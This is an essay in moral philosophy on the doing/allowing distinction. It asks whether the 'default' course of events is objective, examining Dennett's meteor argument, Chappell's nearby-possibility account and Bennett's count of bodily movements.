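# Doing, allowing and the default course of events: is there an objective baseline for interference?

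## The question and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who pushes a boulder onto a stranger does harm, while someone who could stop a boulder rolling toward a stranger but only watches allows harm. The modern debate goes back to a 1967 article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot, and is about what the difference consists in and whether it matters morally. To say that a person changed the course of events, or left it alone, we need some idea of how events were going anyway. Philosophers call this the default, or the baseline, and they disagree about whether it exists in the world or is something people supply.

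Fiona Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, describes two versions of a boulder case. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to a hospital at once. In the first version, a boulder is rolling toward Victor, who cannot get out of its way. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. He does not stop it, and the boulder kills Victor. In the second version, the boulder blocks the only road to the hospital. Bob pushes it, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. In both versions Victor dies, and Bob could have spared him only by giving up his own life. Most people nonetheless think that Bob may refuse to use his car as a barrier but must not push the boulder.

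### Verbs that compare

People would naturally say that Bob interfered when he pushed the boulder, and that in the other version he let it roll on. Both verbs are comparative, since interfering changes the course events were on and letting leaves it unchanged. If Bob had blocked the boulder with his car, he would have prevented a death and saved Victor, and those verbs make sense only if Victor was otherwise going to die. The noun "loss" is similar, because people lose what they had or were going to have. Without some view of what they were going to have, nobody can distinguish a loss from a gain they never received.

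The linguist Leonard Talmy (2000), in *Force Dynamics in Language and Cognition*, traced this pattern through a large part of English, well beyond talk about right and wrong. "The ball was rolling along the green" reports a motion. "The ball kept rolling along the green" also implies that the ball had a tendency, either to stop, which something like the wind overcame, or to keep going, despite resistance from something like stiff grass. "Let" typically describes something that has been blocking a weaker thing's tendency to move and now gives way, as when a plug comes loose and lets the water out of a tank. Talmy adds that this way of thinking about forces often conflicts with modern physics. So although the verbs are good evidence that speakers have a default in mind, they are poor evidence that the water or the boulder has one.

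An agent does harm when they are its author, and allows harm when they fail to prevent it but could have. By this definition, Bob also allows the death in the pushing case, because he could have prevented it by not pushing. Philosophers therefore often write "merely allowing" for cases where the agent is not also the author. The default is the course of events with which we compare an agent's behaviour when we say that the agent changed, prevented or allowed something. To interfere is to make events depart from the default.

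Philosophers who try to define the default usually do so using either counterfactuals or nearby possibilities. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If Bob had fainted before he reached the boulder, it would have stayed on the road." A nearby possibility is a way the world could have gone that differs only slightly from how it actually went, such as one in which Bob sets out a minute later or the boulder starts rolling a little further to the left.

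### The doctrine, and what hangs on it

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm, other things being equal. A justification can appeal to what the agent would lose by acting otherwise. Blair writes in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, that a person may let a child drown if the rescuer would die saving the child, but may not push a child into a pond to save their own life. A justification can also appeal to benefits for other people. In an example from Woollard's earlier survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital. The worker may drive past a third man who lies in the path of a boulder, since the other two would die if the worker stopped. But if the boulder blocks the road, the worker may not push it onto the third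 man to get through.

This does not mean that letting someone die is always the lesser wrong. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, points out that a man can murder his child by allowing it to starve as well as by poisoning it, and that both morality and law recognise this. The American philosopher James Rachels used a similar pair of cases against the doctrine of doing and allowing. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones, who came to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels argued that if Jones is as bad as Smith, then killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

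The philosopher Warren Quinn had an answer, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. The doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify each kind of behaviour, and two kinds can differ in that respect while being equally bad when unjustified. Police need less justification than ordinary citizens to enter a home uninvited, yet an unjustified break-in by police is, if anything, worse. Quinn's answer seems right, and it makes Smith and Jones a poor test of the doctrine, because neither has any justification. The boulder story is a better test because Bob's snakebite gives him the same serious reason in both versions, and we can ask whether that reason is good enough in each.

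Much of practical ethics depends on whether the doctrine is true. If it is false, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia (letting a patient die) is permissible, or to bombing civilians where that would keep the total number of deaths in a war as low as possible. There should also be an outcry about the millions of children whom richer people fail to save from malnutrition and disease. Foot thought it nonsense to pretend that only the law distinguishes between allowing people in poor countries to starve and sending them poisoned food. Rachels, by contrast, argues in *Killing and Starving to Death* that we rank killing as worse because we underestimate how bad letting die is. He begins by asking the reader to picture a starving child in the same room and a sandwich within reach.

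The dispute also bears on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge conduct by its outcomes. Consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. According to Woollard's survey, giving up the doctrine that doing harm is worse would require us to revise ordinary morality radically. Either it would be permissible to kill to protect our personal projects, much as we now let strangers die while we pursue them, or we would have to make constant sacrifices to save other people's lives.

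If the doctrine relies on a default that is only a product of someone's expectations or choice of words, then whether Bob may leave Victor to the boulder would depend on how somebody happened to think about or describe the boulder, and a man's life seems too important to depend on that.

### Moving and keeping still

One might avoid defaults by looking at what the agent's body does. Bob moves the boulder in one version and fails to move the car in the other, so perhaps doing is just action and allowing is just inaction.

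Foot gave a counterexample in which someone does harm by inaction. An actor who does not turn up for a performance will generally spoil it, and we would not say that the actor merely allowed it to be spoiled. Jonathan Bennett (1980) gives the reverse case in *Morality and Consequences*. A man has given his accountant full power of attorney and learns that, through a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to pay for a well in a southern African village. He telephones and cancels the payment, so the village goes without its well because of something he did. Bennett compares him with a man who handles his own money and simply does not send any, and assumes that nobody sees the slightest moral difference between the two. Many philosophers conclude that the caller merely allows the village to decline. In another example, which Woollard borrows from Jeff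 McMahan, a man chases a thief and takes back his own wallet, so the thief cannot pay for an operation and ends up disfigured. Although the owner ran, grabbed and pulled, Woollard judges that he only allowed the disfigurement.

These classifications can be disputed. Bennett classes the telephone call as "because he did" and denies that the distinction matters morally. But anyone who shares the usual reactions needs to explain them, and a default is an obvious way to do so. We take it for granted that the actor will appear and that the money will stay with its owner. Staying at home departs from the expected course of the evening, while the telephone call keeps the money where it was going to be.

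Another set of examples in Bennett's lectures shows that the two distinctions can sort cases differently. A vehicle stands or rolls on ground that slopes down to a cliff. John might give it the push that starts it, kick away a rock that would have stopped it, or leave a rock lying beside its path when he could have put it in the way. The distinction between action and inaction groups the kick with the push. But most people say that John "lets" the vehicle go over the cliff when he kicks the rock away, just as he does when he leaves the rock lying. Philosophers now discuss the kick as a case of barrier removal, which means bringing about a harm by taking away what was holding it back. Bennett says we speak this way because we see the fall as straining to happen, and he could find nothing in the objective world that corresponded to this.

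Foot had already touched on the difficulty when she defined the central kind of allowing, which requires "a sequence thought of as somehow already in train" and something the agent could do to intervene. Her definition does not specify who must think of the sequence this way, or whether they could be mistaken.

### What a default is for

It is easy to talk about "the" default as if it had a single job. It might have any of three.

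A default might be used to distinguish doing from allowing. Bob allows Victor's death if it was already coming and he stands aside, but kills him if it was not coming and his push brought it about. A default might also be used to judge whether someone is worse off. To say that Victor was harmed, or that a village suffered a loss, is to compare how they ended up with how they would otherwise have been, or perhaps with how they were before. Or a default might be used to determine which option needs justifying, so that departing from it requires a reason, while leaving it alone requires a weaker reason or none. Foot relies on a default for this purpose in her later paper *Killing and Letting Die*, where she describes interference as breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one, and holds that this typically takes more to justify than withholding goods or services.

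The same comparison may not serve all these purposes. Woollard describes a bank account whose interest goes to a poor village every month, and which has fed the villagers for over a year. Then the owner takes the money out. Woollard classifies this as merely allowing harm, because the money is the owner's. The villagers are worse off than they were last month, but no worse off than they would have been without the owner's money. In Foot's example of a starving child, the parent who stops providing food allows the death, but withholding the food needs justification as much as poisoning the child would. An argument that establishes a default for one purpose may therefore not establish one for the others.

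### What "objective" could mean

Bennett wanted the line between kinds of conduct to be "clear, objective, and deeply grounded in the natures of things". He also wanted to define it in terms with no moral content. He thought a distinction that changed with the choice of wording would not be worth having. A default could satisfy one of these demands while failing another.

In its most familiar sense, "objective" means independent of anyone's beliefs. The boulder weighs the same whatever Bob thinks, and an objective default would hold even if everyone had expected something else. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that defaults are objective in this sense. Dennett (2024), in *Cesta k inteligencii*, uses a story of two meteors to argue that the default is only what someone expected. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, a change of wording is enough to reverse most people's choices.

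Objectivity might instead mean that the default is not arbitrary, so that there is a reason to use this comparison rather than a rival. Suppose, following another of Woollard's cases, that Bob's car is already parked in the boulder's path and he drives it away to get to the hospital. If he had fallen asleep at the wheel, the car would have stayed put and Victor would have lived, so on this comparison Bob does harm. If Bob had never existed, there would presumably have been no car there and Victor would have died, so on this comparison Bob allows harm. Both are factual answers to the question of what would have happened without Bob, and neither depends on anyone's opinion, but the facts about the car and the boulder don't determine which comparison to make.

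Finally, an objective default might be one free of moral assumptions. Woollard varies the case so that the car belongs to Victor, and now counts Bob as doing harm when he drives it off, although only the ownership has changed. Bennett noticed that whether we say someone killed a houseplant by not watering it likewise depends largely on whose job it was to water it. A default that draws on ownership or duty need not be arbitrary, and someone who thinks there are moral facts may well regard it as independent of belief too. But it risks arguing in a circle. If we must know what Bob owes Victor before we can say whether he did harm or allowed it, we can't then use the answer to work out what he owes.

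### Three tests

Any proposed default must therefore be objective in one of these senses, sort the clear cases correctly, and carry moral weight, so that it makes sense for a decent person to care which side of the line an action falls on. The two original boulder cases count for a lot in the second test because almost everyone agrees about them. The cancelled payment and the kicked rock count for less, since a theorist may have good reasons to reject the usual verdict on them.

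The demand for moral weight has proved the hardest to combine with the others. According to Woollard's survey, defenders of the doctrine must first analyse the distinction and then show that it matters, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Critics such as Bennett and Shelly Kagan, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that no account could both match our intuitive sorting and be morally relevant. Their doubt is understandable. The more a line depends on physical facts alone, the less obvious it is why anyone's permission to let Victor die should follow it. A line that depends on rights and duties is morally important from the start, but only under assumptions that a critic may reject. In his lectures, Bennett drew the line by comparing the different ways a person could move his body, and concluded that the side an action fell on made no moral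 difference in itself.

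## Dennett's argument that the default is only what someone expected

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett came to the subject of defaults through free will and robot design. He presented "A Route to Intelligence: Oversimplify and Self-Monitor" at an Oxford workshop in 1984, and it appeared in print in 2022. *Cesta k inteligencii* is its Slovak translation. The paper's main example comes from his book *Elbow Room*, also from 1984. Dennett draws no conclusion there about doing and allowing harm. The philosopher Richard Chappell made that connection in a blog post, *Natural Baselines* (2008), where he asks whether there is any real default for an agent's actions to interfere with.

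### From actual history to anticipated history

Dennett starts with a family of verbs that he thought philosophers had neglected. It includes "avoid", "prevent", "promote" and, most basic of all, "change". These are the verbs of someone who hopes to change the course of history, if only in a small corner of the world. Taken literally, he thinks, that hope is absurd. His reasoning can be set out in five steps:

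1. History is the sequence of events that actually happen.
2. Nobody can change that sequence. People readily accept this about the past, but it is equally true of the future, which consists of whatever is in fact going to happen.
3. So when someone "changes the course of history", the course they change must be something other than actual history.
4. What they have in mind is an anticipated history: the way things are going to go, other things being equal, unless someone does something, or until someone does, or in spite of what someone does.
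5. "Change", "avert" and "prevent" therefore compare events with an anticipated history, and have no use without one, even when we apply them to lifeless objects.

The second step doesn't imply fatalism, because what Bob does still helps to make the future what it is. If he drives his car into the boulder's path, then his driving there is part of the future, and so is Victor's survival. But Bob doesn't change the future, because it never contained Victor's death.

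In the fifth step, Dennett makes the bold claim that even a sea wall prevents a flood only by comparison with a course of events that somebody projects. This is more surprising than the claim that a person who prevents something has thoughts about the future.

### The two meteors

Astronomers discover a meteor heading for Earth. They calculate that it will strike North America on Tuesday and that nobody can stop it. Shortly before the predicted impact, an unexpected second meteor knocks the first one off course, and the first narrowly misses Earth. It seems natural to say that the second meteor averted a catastrophe.

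But the second meteor had been on that path all along, so this was no miracle. The astronomers had failed to notice it until the last moment. If they had spotted both meteors at the same time, they could have predicted that the two would meet, and nobody would have been frightened. Dennett concludes that "there was never going to be a catastrophe", only a "mis-anticipated" one. We talk of averting because we compare the history we expected with the one we got, look for the event that made the difference, and call it the act of averting.

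Dennett could have supported his case by adding that a collision changes the paths of both meteors. We say the second meteor interfered with the first because we were already following the first, and because the first was a danger to us. Someone who lived where the second meteor was heading might say that the first one interfered. The physics of the collision gives us no reason to call either meteor's path the default.

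### Why a planner needs a default

Dennett argues that nothing could act intelligently in real time without projecting how things will go. This is his answer to the objection that a mistaken forecast seems a poor basis for so many useful verbs. His example is a robot that must look after its own interests, whatever interests its makers give it. The robot could always gather more information or think for longer, but it has limited time to act, which Dennett calls Hamlet's problem. Its designer therefore has to make it ignore most of what it could find out.

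He suggests that the designer sort the contents of the robot's world into four groups. The robot treats the first group as fixed and never checks it. Human vision does something similar when it assumes that moving objects have rigid parts, as arms and wrists do, which lets us quickly work out where they will be next. Things in the second group change, but too little to matter, so the robot lumps them together, much as an anteater eats ants by the batch while an insect-eating bird has to follow each fly. The third group is worth tracking, so the robot samples how these things have moved and projects their paths forward. Dennett means this group to include food supplies and inflation as well as flying objects. The robot has to treat everything else as random, even if it isn't.

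Because the robot can't tell whether an item will end up in state A, B or C, it must treat all three as possible. Dennett calls this epistemic possibility, which is what is possible as far as a particular agent knows. The more the agent learns, the fewer possibilities remain. But an agent can never predict its own choices in detail, since it would have to predict its own predicting, and so on without end. Dennett could forecast that he would drink more than zero and fewer than four cups of tea at breakfast, but he still had to decide how many. A planner therefore starts from a default, which is its projection of how things will go unless it acts, and then considers what it could do about that.

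Spelling out even a simple default is hard, a difficulty that artificial intelligence researchers call the frame problem. A program that controls a robot stacking coloured blocks needs rules implying that moving one block doesn't change the positions or colours of the others. Too many things stay the same to write a separate rule for each, and a general rule that blocks keep their colours fails once the robot can paint them. Dennett admitted that he had no good solution.

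This is a strong case that agents need defaults, but it doesn't follow that defaults exist only in agents' heads. The assumption of rigid parts works because most of the moving things that mattered to our ancestors did have rigid parts. A robot that expected boulders to stop halfway down a slope would not last as long as one that expected them to keep rolling, because boulders usually do keep rolling.

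### Not actual, or only not known?

Dennett's first three steps are hard to deny. They establish that when someone changes or prevents something, the default is a course of events that never happens. The fourth step adds the further claim that somebody anticipates this course of events. But many truths about what doesn't happen don't depend on anyone's beliefs. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks and nobody ever thinks about it. In a later book, Dennett himself used the example of a steamship that is travelling at 20 knots but can do 25.

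So the argument needs the extra premise that we can compare what happened only with an unrealised history that somebody projects. The meteor story is meant to persuade us of this, but it is easy to confuse two claims about the first meteor. Once we know about both meteors, it is false that the first was going to hit Earth. It is still true that the first would have hit Earth if the second had not been there. An astronomer who knew everything from the start could accept both claims and, without ever having expected a disaster, tell a worried public that the second meteor would prevent the first from reaching them.

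Dennett could reply that an anticipated history need not be one that anybody believes will happen. The astronomer can leave out the second meteor, project the path of the first, and compare the result with what will happen. This is probably the better way to read him, since it fits the phrase "other things being equal" and his planner, which projects a future that it may not intend to allow. But the default then depends on what we leave out of the projection, not on ignorance, and once we have settled what to leave out, the laws of motion determine where the first meteor goes. *Natural Baselines* also resists Dennett's conclusion, on the grounds that the meteor was literally on course for Earth and that the catastrophe may occur in most nearby possibilities.

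### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A recent asteroid lets us compare Dennett's story with a real forecast. A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid is roughly 60 metres wide, big enough to cause severe damage to the area it struck, and the first calculations left a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January 2025 the chance stood at 1.2%, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). (IAWN is the International Asteroid Warning Network, which issues a warning when the chance for an object wider than about ten metres exceeds 1%.)

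On 18 February the figure reached 3.1%, which NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes as the highest probability the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5% after one night and to 0.28% after the next. By 24 February it was 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000.

The asteroid still had a chance of hitting the Moon, which rose to 4.3%. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. The following month NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact as well, and it now expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the astronomers who analysed the Webb data also ruled out any collision with Earth in the next hundred years.

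It would be odd to say that anything averted an impact. NASA explained that the lunar forecast had changed because it knew more precisely where the asteroid would be, not because the orbit had shifted. The earlier rise and fall was not unusual either. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that such probabilities often climb at first and then drop quickly to zero. As astronomers rule out possible orbits, those that hit Earth may make up a growing share of the remainder, until new data exclude them too.

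This is awkward for the idea that averting is just a matter of failed expectations. On Dennett's account, we look for the event that explains why things did not turn out as we expected. With 2024 YR4, that event was a series of telescope observations, and nobody thinks the telescopes averted anything. A 3.1% chance is far from an expectation of disaster, but the telescopes would not have averted anything even if the figure had been 97%. Dennett's second meteor changed the first one's path, while the telescopes only changed the forecast, and we can't explain this difference by asking what people expected.

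Suppose that governments had panicked in February 2025 and sent a spacecraft that nudged the asteroid onto a slightly wider path, and that someone later recalculated the old orbit and found that it missed Earth anyway. We would then say that the governments only thought they had averted an impact. Dennett's astronomers also made a mistaken forecast, yet even after they discover it we can still say that the second meteor saved North America. The difference is that the first meteor would have hit without the second, whereas the asteroid would have missed Earth without the spacecraft.

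### Whose expectation counts?

People seldom have exactly the same expectations. On the day NASA put the chance of an impact at 3.1%, ESA put it at 2.8%. In the meteor story, an amateur astronomer might have spotted the second meteor a week early and kept quiet. If the default is whatever someone expected, the second meteor averted a catastrophe relative to everyone else's expectations but not relative to the amateur's.

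People don't use "averted" the way they use "surprising", though one could accept Dennett's argument and treat the two words alike. The same result can surprise you and not me without either of us being wrong. But when people argue about whether a vaccination campaign averted an epidemic, they assume that someone is wrong. They look at infection rates in places that had no campaign, and they don't think that finding out who had expected an epidemic would settle it.

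If the best-informed observer's expectations set the default, then in a deterministic world nobody would ever have averted, prevented or changed anything, because an observer with complete information would expect exactly what happens. We could instead use what a reasonable person would have expected, but we would then need a view about how much a reasonable person ought to know, and the default would no longer be simply what someone expected.

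Whose expectation counts matters more when somebody gets killed. In the version of the boulder case where the boulder is blocking the road, Bob pushes it down the slope. Suppose he wrongly believes that it is about to roll down by itself and kill Victor. Compared with what Bob expected, his push made no difference to whether Victor lived. If his expectations set the default, he did Victor no harm and at most allowed him to die. This can't be right. Bob killed Victor, though his mistake may excuse the killing and we might blame him less because of it.

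Other people's expectations don't work any better. Suppose Bob's sister knows him well and is sure that he will push the boulder and that Victor will die. When this happens, events don't depart from what she expected, but Bob has still killed Victor.

Dennett's account of planning suggests a way to handle the sister's case. A planner doesn't forecast its own choices, so we could define the default as what someone expects to happen apart from the agent's action. The sister would then ask what she expects to happen if Bob leaves the boulder alone, and she would get the right answer. Bob would still get the wrong one, because he is mistaken about the boulder. To correct him, we have to say how firmly the boulder was actually resting on the road.

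This counts against using Dennett's argument as a quick proof that the line between doing and allowing depends on somebody's state of mind, but not against his explanation of how planners think.

### Avoidance in *Freedom Evolves*

Dennett returned to these verbs in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), where he argues that we can have free will even if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that at any instant there is exactly one physically possible future. Many people think everything in a deterministic world would be inevitable. Dennett points out that "inevitable" means "unavoidable", and argues that such a world can contain things that are good at avoiding.

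Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. The starting pattern and this rule fix everything that follows. Yet enthusiasts have found patterns called gliders, which travel across the grid, and eaters, which destroy gliders and then repair themselves. Enthusiasts can also design larger patterns that dodge, deflect or survive collisions.

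In *Determinism and Inevitability*, Steward (2006) sets out the argument Dennett builds on this. In some deterministic worlds, avoiders avoid harms, so some things are avoided. Whatever is avoided is avoidable, so not everything in those worlds is inevitable, and determinism does not imply inevitability.

Dennett has an imaginary critic called Conrad raise the obvious objection. Conrad says that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't, and in Conway's grid whatever was going to happen does happen. Dennett replies with the example of ducking a baseball that is flying towards your face. The ball was "never really going to" hit you, because the light bouncing off it triggered the defences that evolution gave you, but you still avoided it.

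The baseball example supports Dennett's argument better than the meteor example does. The second meteor would have done the same thing without the astronomers' forecast, whereas your anticipation of the baseball is part of what makes you duck. But you anticipate that the ball will hit you unless you duck, and that is true because of the ball's path and where your head is, so the default in this example doesn't come from ignorance.

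Steward grants, for the sake of argument, that the patterns in Conway's grid avoid things, but objects that this doesn't answer people who think determinism makes everything inevitable. They mean everything that actually happens, while Dennett argues only that some collisions that never happened were avoidable. He needs to show that those collisions could have happened.

Dennett's account of "could have" might help. The British philosopher J. L. Austin once missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. On Dennett's view, whether Austin was right depends on which possible worlds we consider. If determinism is true and we consider only worlds exactly like ours just before the stroke, there is only one, and Austin misses. But if we include worlds that differ in tiny ways, he holes the putt in some of them, and Dennett thinks this is the sense of "could" we normally care about.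 Steward objects that "inevitable" ought to vary in the same way. Austin's miss would then be avoidable in one sense and inevitable in another, and the origin of the word "inevitable" gives us no reason to ignore the second sense. Steward also doubts that "could have" is mainly about other worlds, because when Austin says he could have holed the putt, he is claiming an ability he had in this one.

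In a review of the book, Fischer (2003) similarly objects that Dennett is too quick to dismiss the freedom that determinism would take away, though he agrees that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world. Fischer argues that when we think we have several options, we picture them as paths that branch off from the actual past, with the laws of nature held fixed. A benefit along one of these paths matters to our decision only if we can "get there from here".

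Fischer's picture does not help anyone looking for an objective default. If determinism is true, the only path leading on from the actual past is the one events in fact take. If determinism is false, there may be several paths, but we cannot tell from the branching which of them is the way things were going anyway.

Another critic, Alfred Mele, raised an objection more about autonomy than defaults. As Fischer describes it, Mele imagines two women, Ann and Beth, who are psychologically alike except that a neuroscientist implanted some of Beth's crucial attitudes. Mele uses the pair to argue that an agent's history matters to whether she is autonomous, in which case being good at foreseeing and avoiding harm is not enough for autonomy.

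Dennett, in *Natural Freedom*, replied that Mele's thought experiments rely on a dubious appeal to mere logical possibility. Fischer defends the Basic Argument, which says that if determinism is true, we could act differently only if we had power over the past or the laws of nature. Dennett replied to Fischer that he and his co-author Christopher Taylor had chosen to sidestep this argument, and asked who bore the burden of proof. He accepted that determinism rules out some kinds of free will but denied that those kinds matter.

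Taylor and Dennett define the power to cause an event by looking at worlds similar to ours, as Ackermans explains in *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument*. Roughly, I have that power if there is a similar world in which I act in a certain way and the event happens, and if in the worlds like that one the event happens only when I act that way. Having this power over an event doesn't give me power over everything the event requires. Suppose a match lights only if I strike it and only if there is oxygen in the room. It doesn't follow that there is oxygen in the room only if I strike the match. Similarly, even if I could act differently only in a world with a slightly different past, it doesn't follow that I have any power over the past.

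This definition doesn't mention what anyone expects. In 1984 Dennett held that an alternative was possible relative to what some agent knew, but by 2003 he held that Austin could have holed his putt because of what happens in similar worlds, whether or not anybody has thought about them. Dennett never gave up the agent's point of view entirely. Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, reads him as holding that we have real options from our own limited perspective even if we have none from a God's-eye view, and notes that critics call such options an illusion. But if similar worlds can settle whether Austin could have holed a putt, they might also settle whether the first meteor was really set to hit North America, and then the astronomers' expectations would not matter.

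## The default as what most possibilities lead to

In 2005, Chappell asked what sort of fact could make it true that a survivor was saved from death, when we might equally say that death failed to occur. His 2008 post *Natural Baselines*, which discusses Dennett's meteors, suggests that the default is whatever happens in most nearby possibilities. If the first meteor hits Earth in most of them, then a catastrophe really was on the way, regardless of what the astronomers expected.

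Chappell explains how most nearby possibilities could end with the first meteor hitting Earth. A small change to the second meteor's path might make it miss the first, which is a small target, while the same change to the first meteor's path might well leave it heading for Earth, which is a large one. The collision that saved us would then be a fluke. Chappell accepts that if most nearby possibilities did not end in an impact, the first meteor was never objectively set to hit Earth.

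The same idea lets him distinguish losses from gains that someone never received. If you were overwhelmingly likely to get some benefit and then didn't, you have lost something. He thinks it also shows which wording of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem is better, since the default there is that everybody dies.

### Local courses and overall defaults

In the comments on the post, a reader, Alex, asked about two meteors whose paths depend on each other. Suppose the second meteor's gravity helps put the first on course for Earth. If we move the second meteor far enough away that the two don't collide, the first no longer heads for Earth. Earth is then safe in most nearby possibilities, so on Chappell's account no impact was on the way. But we would still want to say that the second meteor deflected the first.

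Chappell conceded the point. He replied that when we say something was deflected, we are talking about its local course, meaning the path it is currently following. The overall default covers everything that happens in most nearby possibilities, which can include deflections. So a meteor can be on course for Earth locally without being set to hit it overall.

The split also appears in less dramatic cases. A train that pulls into a terminus every evening is on course to hit the buffers until the driver brakes, and in nearly all nearby possibilities the driver does brake. It would be strange to say that the driver averts a disaster every evening, so "avert" seems to go with the overall default, while "deflect" and "slow down" go with the local course.

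### How near is nearby?

To count nearby possibilities, we have to decide how far they may differ from what actually happened. Suppose the two meteors arrive at the same point on a line, and the second deflects the first if it passes within 1 km. We then shift each path along the line by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. If each shift has standard deviation *s*, the gap between the meteors has standard deviation *s* × √2.

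With *s* at 10 km, the gap has a standard deviation of about 14 km, and the meteors pass within 1 km of each other in only about 6% of possibilities. Earth is so big that shifts of this size rarely make the first meteor miss it. Impact is therefore the default. With *s* at 0.3 km, the second meteor deflects the first in about 98% of possibilities, so safety is the default, even though the actual meteors are unchanged.

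The answer changes again if we allow very large shifts. If the first meteor is heading for the centre of Earth and we ignore Earth's gravity, then with *s* at 20,000 km it misses without help about three quarters of the time. Safety is then the default again. On these assumptions, impact is the default only when *s* is between about 1 km and about 9,400 km.

It is hard to say what determines the right value of *s*. We might use the astronomers' margin of error, but then a better telescope could change the default from a collision to a miss, and the default would again depend on what people know. We might instead use the amount by which sunlight and the gravity of other bodies actually disturb such paths, but that amount depends on the starting time we choose. Small disturbances on the day before impact make little difference, whereas the same disturbances a million years earlier could send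 the meteors almost anywhere. Making *s* as small as possible doesn't avoid the problem either. Unless events were very finely balanced, the nearest possibilities all turn out as the actual one did, so nobody would have averted anything.

Chappell's best reply is probably that we don't need a single right value. A boulder halfway down a steep slope will keep rolling whether we shift it by a centimetre or a metre, so there is a clear default. Where the answer depends on which reasonable value we choose, he could say that there is no default, much as he does for a catastrophe that isn't robust. There would then be objective defaults in many cases, but not all.

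Even so, Chappell wrote that his default certainly didn't match the ordinary distinction between doing and allowing, and he didn't expect it to have much moral significance, if any. He gave no reasons, but the boulder case suggests one. If Bob is so determined to reach the hospital that he pushes the boulder onto Victor in nearly every nearby possibility, then Victor's death is the default and Bob's push does not depart from it. A killing would therefore count less as interference if the killer were more determined.

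Reliable rescuers create the opposite problem. If a lifeguard has never failed to dive in, survival is the default for swimmers who get into trouble at that beach. If the lifeguard stays in the chair one day and a swimmer drowns, the drowning departs from the default, though the lifeguard has only allowed it. The swimmer may have lost a protection that other swimmers had. So Chappell's default might help us judge whether someone ended up worse off, but we can't use it to determine who did the harm.

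### Bennett's count of movements

Jonathan Bennett instead counted the ways an agent could have moved. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his account, an agent is positively relevant to an upshot, or outcome, if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it, and negatively relevant otherwise. If I pour salt on a slug and it dies, I am positively relevant to its death, because most of the other things I could have done would have left it alive. If a car crushes the slug because I didn't move it off the road, I am negatively relevant, because the slug would still have died if I had done most of the other things I could have done.

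In the fuller version, which Bennett sets out in *Negation and Abstention*, we first collect the facts about the agent's surroundings. We then look for the weakest (least informative) fact about the agent's conduct that would complete a causal explanation of the upshot. If the vehicle is already rolling toward the cliff and a nearby rock could stop it, the fact that the agent smiled doesn't explain the crash. The fact that he turned and walked away would complete the explanation, but it is more informative than necessary. The weakest fact that completes it is that he didn't put the rock in the vehicle's path. If the vehicle was standing still, we need the more informative fact that he pushed it hard enough to start it moving.

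Bennett then pictures all the ways the agent could have moved at that moment, including keeping still, as points in a square. A fact about the agent's conduct is negative if it holds across nearly the whole square, and positive if it holds only in a tiny part. If it holds in about half the square, there is no answer to whether it is positive or negative. An agent is positively relevant to an upshot when the weakest fact about the agent's conduct that explains the upshot is positive, and negatively relevant when that fact is negative.

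Whether a fact is negative does not depend on whether the sentence reporting it contains the word "not". Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, imagines a sceptic who invents the verb "ose", which means not to close. The sceptic can then report, without a "not", that an accident happened because the crossing keeper osed the gate. But the fact is still negative, because nearly every way the keeper could have moved would have been a way of osing the gate.

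This account gives the result we would hope for in Bob's case. When the boulder is resting on the road, nearly anything he does other than push it will leave Victor alive, but once it is rolling, nearly anything he does other than drive into its path will leave Victor to die. Bob's determination no longer matters, because we count everything his body could do, however unlikely he was to do it. We also don't have to choose the size of a neighbourhood, since the limits of Bob's body set the limits of the square. In effect, the default is what would happen almost whatever the agent did, and we can work it out without asking what anybody expects or owes.

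### Measuring the square

There are infinitely many ways of kicking a rock and infinitely many ways of not kicking it, so we can't compare the two by counting. Bennett thought that this ruled out any general comparison of possible worlds but that movement was a special case, because we have objective measures of space and time. He proposed that two descriptions of movement take up the same area if they are equally specific. In his example, one description has an object drifting north-east at 5 miles per hour and the other has it drifting south-west at 7, both with margins of 1.5 degrees and 1 mile per hour.

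He then imagines dividing the ways of moving the rock into a few dozen kinds of push or kick. Each has an "echo", a very similar movement that narrowly fails to move the rock. The echoes together take up as much of the square as the successes, but they are only a small part of all the ways of not moving the rock.

But "equally specific" can mean different things. If we plot velocities on a flat chart, with speed as the distance from the centre, Bennett's margins cover 40% more area at 7 miles per hour than at 5. Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, uses a similar chart, on which the velocities open to a person fill a disc and those up to half of top speed fill a quarter of it. Moving at more than half of top speed therefore takes up three quarters of the disc and counts as negative, which Pruss thinks is quite wrong. Bennett could reply that a ratio of three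 to one is too small to make it negative, but he would still have to accept that moving at more than a tenth of top speed is negative, because it takes up 99% of the disc.

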